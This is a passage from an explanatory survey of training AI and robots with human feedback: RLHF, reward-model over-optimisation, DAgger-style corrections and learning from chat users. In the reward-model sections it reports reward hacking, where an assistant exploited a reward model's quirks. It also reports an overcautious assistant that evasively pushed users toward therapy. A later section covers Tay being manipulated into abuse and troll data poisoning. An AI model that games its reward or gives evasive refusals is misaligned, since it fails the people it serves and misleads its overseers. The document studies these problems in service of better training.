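Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after the first step. The second term penalises moving away from π₀. If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 8%, the logarithm is log 8 ≈ 2.1, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.2. The average of this logarithm over π's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far training has moved a model.

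Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. But labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues stress that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, not human values in general.

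Developers can repeat the second and third steps indefinitely, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. In practice, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used answers from models that had not yet been through the third step. Its training was therefore closer to the version of Pong where people gave all their labels early than to the one where labelling alternated with training, but it still worked. The penalty probably helped by keeping the model's answers similar to those people had already compared.

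### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model only estimates what people want. Over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, happens when further training raises the estimated reward while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a reward model's scores stay reliable as an assistant is trained on them. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained an assistant to score well on the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model began to give higher scores than the second. The assistant had started to benefit from quirks of the first model that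 the second did not share.

An earlier version of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. This happened because workers who tried to provoke harmful answers had to choose the more harmful of two, so the data contained many answers to avoid but few thoughtful responses to difficult requests. Evasive answers scored very well, so the assistant learned to avoid harmful answers, much as the Pong agent had learned to avoid losing.

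Studying the effect with people is expensive, since someone has to judge the answers again at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained other reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against those. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the resulting curve for the true reward as

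R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data (this β is not the penalty's). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20. It falls to 1.5 at a divergence of 55 and reaches 0 at 148, where the model is no better than before training. The reward model's own score gives no warning of this.

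The penalty in InstructGPT's formula limits d but does not make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not measurably improve true reward at a given distance from the starting model. Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself to predict people's choices, using β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods.

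More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the KL divergence may be at most K. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from about 7 to 14. A developer can then safely move the model about twice as far, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again stood in for people. The theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good. Comparing answers from a model that has already learned from earlier labels breaks that assumption, so it may get around the limit.

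### Fixed or fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons about once a week. They had crowdworkers choose between answers from their best current assistants, added these choices to the old ones, and trained new reward models and new assistants on all of them. They reasoned that reward models become unreliable at high scores because their training data contains few very good answers, and that better assistants would supply more. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, so they used several versions of the assistant at once. The comparisons became harder as the answers improved. A reward model trained on all the data predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest models, but only 67% between answers from the latest.

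To check that the improvement did not simply come from having more data, they trained two assistants with the same settings. One learned from 44,000 early comparisons, and the other from an equally large mixture with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence because real people both supplied the labels and judged the result, but it covers only helpfulness and a single pair of runs. Also, a third of the mixture came from an intermediate stage, in which an early reward model had picked the best of several answers.

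Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of the process, using small language models and simulated labels. After the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the true reward below its starting level. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed above that level even when the reward model was trained only on the latest batch of comparisons, so the improvement did not come from more data alone. Training on all the batches worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation.

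Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to discard the trained policy and start each round from the original model, using the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, despite the new labels. An agent that learns continuously after release doesn't get this kind of reset unless its developers build one in.

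The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They compared training on a fixed set of choices between the starting model's answers with a method that updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. Fewer than 20,000 choices collected this way matched the result of 200,000 fixed ones. They project a thousandfold gain in efficiency at a million choices, extrapolating from experiments with 200,000 training prompts.

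Some of the saving came from freshness, and some came from choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win in each possible pair. The program then asked about the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be informative, while comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would be nearly useless. Christiano and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea with three reward models, and it made the results worse on some tasks. In earlier methods of this kind, frequent updates made performance collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

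Fresh data doesn't help every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and fresh data for training three models with DPO. The fixed data contained answers from an existing collection, while the fresh data contained the model's own current answers. The same AI judge labelled both. The table shows how often each model's answers then beat a set of reference answers, as a length-adjusted percentage.

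| Model | Before training | Fixed | Fresh | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr (7B) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from fresh data as from fixed data. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from fresh data as from fixed data, but after a round on fixed data it did far better with fresh data than with more fixed data. Phi-2 got worse with fresh data, both at first and after a round on fixed data. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own answers only once those are good enough. Comparing two poor answers identifies the better one, but doesn't give the model an example of a good answer if it never produces one. The survey *Large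 Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit.

This qualifies an argument in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) that fresh data matters most when the best policy is far from the starting model. Zephyr started far from the best policy, but it needed to train on other models' answers first. For a weak model, it seems most sensible to train on fixed data and then on fresh data, though that did not help Phi-2.

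Cost is the other reason to use fixed data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive and slow. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current model generates a batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and these are mixed with older data. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents that carry out long research tasks, training without further interaction on about 21,000 pairs built from its own model's best and worst attempts. The newly generated data reflects the model's behaviour when training begins, but does so less accurately as the model changes.

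### AI judges and checkable answers

AI models made the choices in all of these 2025 and 2026 experiments comparing fixed with fresh labels. Using an AI judge makes it practical to label hundreds of thousands of pairs and to repeat a run under different conditions, but it also means that the judge's choices count as correct by definition. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to label the training data and to measure the final win rate, so their result shows how efficiently a model can learn that judge's preferences. They chose a judge much larger than the models in training, hoping the results would carry over to people.

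AI judges still depend on people. Asghari and colleagues' judge had learned from human feedback, so the human labels had moved to an earlier stage, where one set can serve many training runs. An AI judge that never changes is also a fixed reward model, so a policy can over-optimise it. Someone still has to compare its choices with people's from time to time.

Some tasks need no judge. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) trains a model that answers questions about images, using about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions with known answers. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program checks whether they contain the right letter or word. Producing fresh labels then takes almost no effort, which removes the main practical reason for relying on old ones. People, or an earlier process that they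 trust, still have to supply the correct answers.

Checkable rewards cover only part of what people ask for, because some requests, such as a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to check against. About 18% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to early InstructGPT models were classification or question answering, the kinds that are easiest to score automatically, while about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. The checkable share has probably grown since 2022, because assistants now write a lot of code, which programs can test.

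People also decide what "better" means when two aims conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An AI judge can apply either rule, but a person has to choose which. Users now supply judgements too, when they give a thumbs-up or keep a suggestion in a product such as a code editor.

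People judge answers less reliably as the answers grow longer and more technical, for the same reason that people misjudged the robot hand in front of the camera. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. The person would then need to spot a bad argument, which may be easier than judging two long answers unaided, as long as the explanation does not obscure what matters.

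## Teaching by taking over: robots corrected while they work

When a robot goes wrong, a person can take over the controls and show it what to do instead, which a comparison can't do. The simplest way to train a robot is behaviour cloning, in which it copies a person's demonstrations. This often fails, so robotics researchers turned to interventions.

### Why copying goes wrong

Suppose a person demonstrates a racing game by driving several clean laps. The recordings show how to steer in the middle of the track. A policy that copies them will eventually steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge, where the driver never went. It has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes the car further from anything in the recordings.

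Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how much these errors can cost. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete failure. Let ε be the chance that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. If J is the total expected cost, then

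J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

In the worst case, a 1% error rate over 100 steps can lead to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra failures, one at every step. If the copy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and gets everything wrong after its first slip, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. If it recovers immediately after each slip, the average is one.

Now suppose that ε is the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. The limit becomes

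J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the same 1% over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most u. If the expert can always repair a mistake with no more than three bad steps, the limit is 3 instead of 100. But some mistakes can't be repaired. If a robot drops a glass at the start of a job that needs it, the whole job fails, so u is as large as T and the second limit is no better than the first.

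### DAgger: advice for the learner's own mistakes

To make few errors in the states it visits, the copy must be trained on what an expert would do there. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects these expert actions in rounds. In the simplest version, the expert controls the first round, and a policy learns to copy the recording. In each later round, the latest policy takes control, and the expert supplies the right action for every state the policy reaches, but the game does not carry out those actions. The program adds them to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection. After the last round, it keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

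Ross and colleagues tried this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

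They also tested DAgger in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game. A policy trained only on recordings of the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get free. Policies in DAgger's early rounds got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the right action for those states, and later policies learned to jump free.

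DAgger's guarantee has the same form as the second limit, plus a constant. Here, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected. The proof assumes that the number of rounds grows roughly with uT and that each round supplies unlimited data. It also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which suits simple formulas like the kart's but not neural networks in general. The expert must also be able to give the right action in any state, at any moment, whether or not that action has any effect.

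### Letting the person decide when to take over

A planning program can do that, but people find it hard, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018). A driver steers partly by noticing how the car responds. Under the simplest version of DAgger, the car records the driver's steering but does not follow it, so the driver gets no response. Other versions switch control between driver and policy at random, step by step. The car then seems to react late, and drivers may overcorrect. In both cases, the policy learns from steering that differs from how the driver would normally drive.

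In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and lets the policy drive again. Only the person's steering during these recoveries goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car, on a two-lane road with simulated parked cars about 30 metres apart. The driver took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button, while a second person monitored the car for safety. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started with the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the behaviour-cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy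 stayed on the road and had no collisions.

Kelly and colleagues warn that this test was too small for firm conclusions. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy controlled the car more of the time. This fits their explanation that drivers lose the feel of the car, although they did not test it separately. HG-DAgger needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, and they rule the method out for work where nobody can.

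### What a takeover tells the robot

HG-DAgger learns only from what the person does after taking over. The timing is informative too, because people usually take over when the robot has just made a mistake or is about to. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use both kinds of information in a system called Sirius. It sorts recorded steps into demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. Training then maximises the average of

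w(s, a) log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action and w is the weight of that step's category. Interventions get a high weight, and the steps just before them get a low one. Suppose that 1,000 recorded steps include 50 interventions and 50 steps just before them. Plain copying gives the interventions 5% of the total weight. If each intervention counts ten times and the steps before it count for nothing, the interventions' share rises to 500 / 1,400, or about 36%.

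The robot works with its best policy so far while the next one trains on all the data collected up to then. Liu and colleagues report success gains over the best earlier methods of 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real-robot tasks. They also expected operators to intervene differently as the robot improved. A step without a takeover may therefore be weak evidence that the robot acted well, since the decision to take over also depends on how much the operator has come to tolerate.

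A policy that only copies is unlikely to become much more skilful than its teacher, and most people are slow at steering a robot arm by remote control. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, adds a reward to get past this limit. They start with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and train a classifier to recognise success. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects a finished task and 0 otherwise. It then practises while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a small hand controller. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice, and the robot learns the long-term value of its actions from both, much as the mug robot did. Discounting again favours speed, so the robot can become faster than its teacher.

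The tasks included flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, installing a timing belt with two arms and assembling parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. An earlier version of the system had used demonstrations but no corrections. Luo, Xu and colleagues found the corrections crucial, especially for tasks that were hard to learn from scratch.

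Each of those policies learned one task. Newer systems apply the same signals to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes RECAP, a method in which a person corrects the robot as it works. RECAP estimates the advantage of each action, the quantity that COACH took from a trainer's feedback. The model trains with this estimate as an extra input, so it can learn from poor actions without learning to imitate them. In use, the software sets this input to the value for good actions. Robots trained this way folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

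*Learning while Deploying* (2026) applies the idea to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share one policy. The robots' successes and failures, along with human interventions, all go into the same training data. A correction to one robot can therefore improve all 16, but a bad correction can also spread to all of them. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes, with the largest gains on the long jobs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains with fleets of up to 96 robots without any additional expert actions.

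### TIDE: a model that trains while the robot works

RECAP collects data in one phase and trains in the next, so a correction does not help the robot until someone retrains the model. HIL-SERL updates its policy during practice, but it must learn the value of each action from a signal that arrives only when the task is finished. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider this approach unstable for large models, whose actions are harder to evaluate. Their system, TIDE, trains a large model during the working session, using only imitation.

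The model has 3 billion weights and controls two robot arms. It plans 50 actions at a time, a little under two seconds of movement, and predicts what the cameras will see over that period. For each task, it first learns from ordinary demonstrations. The robot then starts work while an operator watches. When the robot has trouble, the operator takes over with a virtual-reality controller, fixes the problem and returns control without restarting the attempt. Each handover deletes the queued actions, so the robot cannot carry out a movement planned for a situation that no longer exists.

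At the end of each attempt, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded. TIDE keeps the successful attempts, including those that needed an intervention to succeed, and discards the rest. Meanwhile, eight GPUs keep training the model on the saved attempts and the original demonstrations. They produce a new version after every five successful attempts. The robot switches versions only between attempts, so each attempt uses a single version.

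In one task, the robot had to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. TIDE kept 41 attempts, totaling 21.6 minutes of movement (38,839 frames). The operator controlled the robot for about 48 seconds of that time (1,432 frames, or 3.69%), but someone had to watch throughout, and these figures exclude the attempts that TIDE discarded.

A rescued attempt still contains the mistake that led to the takeover. Sirius gives less weight to the steps before a takeover. TIDE instead records whether a person or the model produced each action. A block of 50 actions gets a human label if a person produced all of them, or a policy label if the model did, and TIDE leaves mixed blocks out of training. The label is an extra input to the model, which can therefore learn how a person acts in a situation and how its own earlier versions acted, without blending the two. When the robot works alone, the software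 always sets this input to "human".

The main difference from RECAP is that a clumsy correction gets the same label as a skilful one, so nobody has to estimate how good either was. TIDE also keeps the robot's actions, which outnumber the operator's, from dominating the training data. Five of every six training examples come from the new data, and TIDE balances human and policy blocks within it. If the balance is even, the operator's 48 seconds supply roughly 40% of all training examples.

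To test the labels, Gu and colleagues trained two other versions on the bit-insertion task and gave each version 20 trials without human help. Each trial had two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it.

| Version | Milestones reached, out of 40 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 32 | 80.0% |
| Without source labels | 26 | 65.0% |
| New data from human-controlled blocks only | 27 | 67.5% |

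So the robot's own actions helped only when the model could tell them apart from the operator's. The evidence comes from a single task, and a gap of five or six milestones is small. Gu and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary.

### Correcting a policy that does not change

TIDE was also compared with a simpler alternative, in which the operator corrected the starting model for as long as in the TIDE session, but the model trained on the corrections only afterwards, with the same method and number of updates. The other two comparisons were with the starting model itself and a model trained on extra demonstrations, equal in amount to TIDE's new data. The four tasks were inserting the bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel on a hanger and packing a metal chain into a box. Each model had 20 trials per task, with no takeovers.

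TIDE and the fixed-policy method both made more progress than the other two models on all four tasks. Extra demonstrations helped less than the same amount of data from the robot's own attempts, as the theory behind DAgger suggests. TIDE and the fixed-policy method did about equally well. Their progress was the same on bit insertion and towel hanging, and TIDE's was higher on the other two tasks. In 80 trials, TIDE succeeded four more times than the fixed-policy method, once more on each towel task and twice more on chain packing. With 20 trials per task, chance could easily produce differences of that size, and Gu and colleagues describe the final performance as comparable.

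TIDE saved time by training while the robot was collecting data and resetting the task. It makes one update for every five frames it keeps, or about 7,800 updates for bit insertion, which take about 52 minutes at 0.4 seconds each. Its final version was ready within an hour of the first attempt. The fixed-policy method has to do the same work after collection ends, so training during the session saves at most about 52 minutes on this task. The robot can also start to benefit from the training before the session is over.

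This result seems to conflict with the Pong experiment, where collecting all the labels at the start worked poorly. But the Pong agents started untrained, while TIDE's model had already learned from demonstrations of each task, and less than an hour of training may not expose it to many new situations. The operator also takes over when the fixed policy fails, so the data includes later stages of the task that the policy might never reach alone. The two methods' results could differ over months of work. Gu and colleagues did not test that, or whether the model kept its older skills.

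One advantage of waiting is that engineers can test a new policy before any robot uses it. With TIDE, the operator has to catch any new version that is worse. The operator's share of control fell during the bit-insertion session, which could mean that the robot was improving or that the operator had become more willing to let it struggle. The measurements can't separate the two. The trials without takeovers are better evidence of what the robot had learned.

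### Replacing the person who steps in

A person had to pay attention for the entire session to provide those 48 seconds of control. Software can do some of this watching. In HG-DAgger, the policy consists of several neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how much their outputs differed each time the driver took over. They averaged the last quarter of these readings to set a danger threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

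*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically so that one person can supervise several robots. After two rounds of retraining, its human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA started with a higher rate than Sirius, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so there was more room to reduce it.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates the corrections as well. It keeps HIL-SERL's learning method and adds a scheduler that chooses what controls the robot next. The options are the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a task program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns the value of each option with a form of Q-learning, and receives a small penalty whenever it calls for help.

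A scheduler that always picks the reliable helpers would never detect that the policy has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly runs the policy for a period without automatic help, and lengthens these periods after repeated successes. A person can still step in for safety. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate when tested alone rose from 0 to 88%.

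Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.67% of the time on average, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL. The policy still received help during 56.04% of its training steps, about as often as with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of that help came from the automatic helpers. TIDE also needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, but it began with a large pretrained model that had already seen demonstrations of the task.

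That software depends on knowledge about the task. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Without the demonstration controller, success fell to about 50%. In the ring task, the gripper sometimes closed without the ring. When this happened, AutoSERL, an earlier automatic system, moved the arm back to the demonstrated path and continued with the gripper empty. The task program in UniIntervene++ opened the gripper, lined it up again and tried again. Developers need a program like this before training begins, so they have to do some of the teaching in advance.

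### When corrections are inconsistent or inexact

People don't always correct the same mistake in the same way, and all these methods have to allow for that. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on what they remember as well as on what they see, so they may respond differently when the same state comes up again. If an operator steers left around a box one day and right the next, both corrections are right, but a policy that averages them will hit the box.

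A correction may also mean only "not there". Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, give the example of a robot that has to press a bell from above. When the arm comes in from the side, the operator moves it to a better position, but the exact movement matters less than getting the arm away from the side. Their system records both the operator's action and the action the policy had proposed at that moment, and treats the takeover as a preference for one over the other. It then estimates how strongly the preference should still count:

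β = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, human) − Q(s, policy)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with estimated long-term values in place of the totals for two clips. If the operator's action is worth 2 more than the policy's current action, β is 0.88, and training pulls the policy strongly towards the operator's action. If the policy's action has become worth 2 more, β falls to 0.12. An old correction therefore has less influence on training once the robot has found something better, if the estimated values are accurate.

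Mo and colleagues tested this on a task in which a robot had to move a sandbag. When operators guided the robot towards the right path, the preference-based system succeeded in 68% of trials, and SiLRI, a method that relies more on imitation, succeeded in 66%. When operators only moved the robot out of danger, without helping it towards the goal, success fell to 52% for the preference-based system and to 30% for SiLRI, which treated these rough corrections as actions to copy. On the bell task, the preference-based system succeeded in every trial when it learned from both preferences and the task reward, but in only 34% when it learned from preferences alone.

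Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, deal with imperfect corrections by learning a region of actions close to those that people chose. The robot can take whichever action it estimates to be best inside the region, and training pulls it back when it goes outside. On a cable-routing task, the robot succeeded 90% of the time after about 70 minutes of training, compared with 45% when training also penalised departures from a typical human action inside the region. Each figure comes from one training run. But removing the region raised success from 95% to 100% on a gear-assembly task, and the researchers suggest that such limits may do more harm when corrections are inconsistent.

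HIL-SERL's results have varied widely between laboratories. Its developers reported nearly perfect success on most tasks, and Lin and colleagues measured an average success rate of 83.67%. Mo and colleagues got between 16% and 98% on three tasks, while Luo, Wang and colleagues got no more than 16.7% on any of five. The robots, tasks, training budgets and people making the corrections all differed. None of these comparisons measured how much the operator contributed, so a published success rate is a poor guide to how well the method will work with a different operator.

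## Learning from users' approval: Cobot, Tay and GPT-4o

Researchers can choose the people who correct a robot and explain the task to them, but developers can't choose who uses a released product. Users give feedback when they feel like it and for their own reasons, and a few want the product to fail. Developers still want to learn from users because their feedback costs almost nothing and comes from the people the product is meant for.

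### Cobot: five months in a chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and type commands to act out gestures such as hugs. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with 5 to 20 people. At first it spoke only when someone addressed it. In May 2000 its developers let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes this experiment.

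Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people, comment on the mood of the room, bring up sport or politics in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a LambdaMOO word game in which people signed up to a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky". Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, and it counted some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker versions of the same signals. Cobot attributed all this feedback to the most recent of its chosen actions. But it was still answering users' questions, so it attributed some of the praise for its answers to the wrong action.

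Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward each action would bring from that person. To choose an action, it mixed the policies it had learned for everyone in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because users' tastes differ, and a single learner would have had to discover how much its rewards depended on who was present. It would also have learned slowly, because it would have had only about 630 pieces of feedback a month to account for the presence or absence of some 250 people, and users who saw no effect from their training would soon have stopped. The developers also expected a few people to do a lot of training and didn't want them to control how Cobot treated everyone else.

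By 10 October, Cobot had taken 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Of these people, 218 gave 20 or fewer each, while 15 gave at least 50 each. One of the 15, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. Together, the 15 must have given at least 40% of the feedback.

User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S preferred comments on the room, whose share rose from 11% to 38%. When M arrived, Cobot started many more roll calls, and when M left, it went back to a more even mix. For most other users, the learned policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback or shown no consistent preference.

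Yet Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people in LambdaMOO value novelty, so an action that amused them in May might irritate them by August, and partly because satisfied people stop giving feedback. Suppose Cobot gets four actions in ten right and a user rewards half of those, giving two rewards per ten actions. If Cobot later gets nine in ten right but the user rewards only one of them, its average reward has halved while its performance has more than doubled. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

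The researchers therefore compared M's average reward for each action with how often Cobot chose it, and found that the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that Cobot learned the preferences M had expressed, but it can't show whether M still enjoyed roll calls in October.

People also adapted to Cobot. Before it began to learn from rewards, it could tell users who interacted with whom. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that this service raised the share of Living Room activity directed at Cobot from 0.3% to over 5%. Some users competed for a higher place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates. The service stayed on during the learning experiment, so some of the hugs that Cobot counted as rewards may have been attempts to climb the list.

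### Tay and the problem of hostile teachers

A hostile user could do only limited damage to Cobot, because it had just nine actions and mixed each person's preferences with other people's. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, could post free text to anyone on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours, after it posted racist and sexist abuse. By 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

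A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, so it is hard to tell from the posts how much Tay had learned. Either way, Microsoft let strangers influence what the bot said in public, with too little protection against those who meant harm.

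Meta took more precautions with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta wanted to improve the bot with data from its conversations, but *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the launch report, specifies that training happens in large batches and never while the bot is talking to people. This gave the researchers time to separate useful teachers from hostile or careless ones.

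Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test for methods of learning from users when some of them are trolls. Simulated users each supplied about ten messages, labelled safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. Helpers always labelled correctly. In most of the tests, half of the users were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and lazy trolls often labelled at random. "Gaslight" trolls wrote only offensive messages, in language that hid the offence, and labelled them all safe.

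To find bad labels, the researchers trained the classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. A single disagreement may be the classifier's mistake, but many disagreements with one user suggest that the user is a troll. The table shows the classifier's final error rate as a percentage.

| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
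|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 8 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 13 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Removing a whole user throws away that person's correct labels too, which is why it works best in combination with removing single labels. A gentler method gives each label x a trust score:

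score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a doubtful label with f = 0.5 scores 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.9. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.35, and the program can discard it. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a version of this method was better at detecting poor messages than judging each message separately.

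None of these filters helped against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' messages. This is a serious gap, because people who wanted to repeat the attack on Tay could behave the same way.

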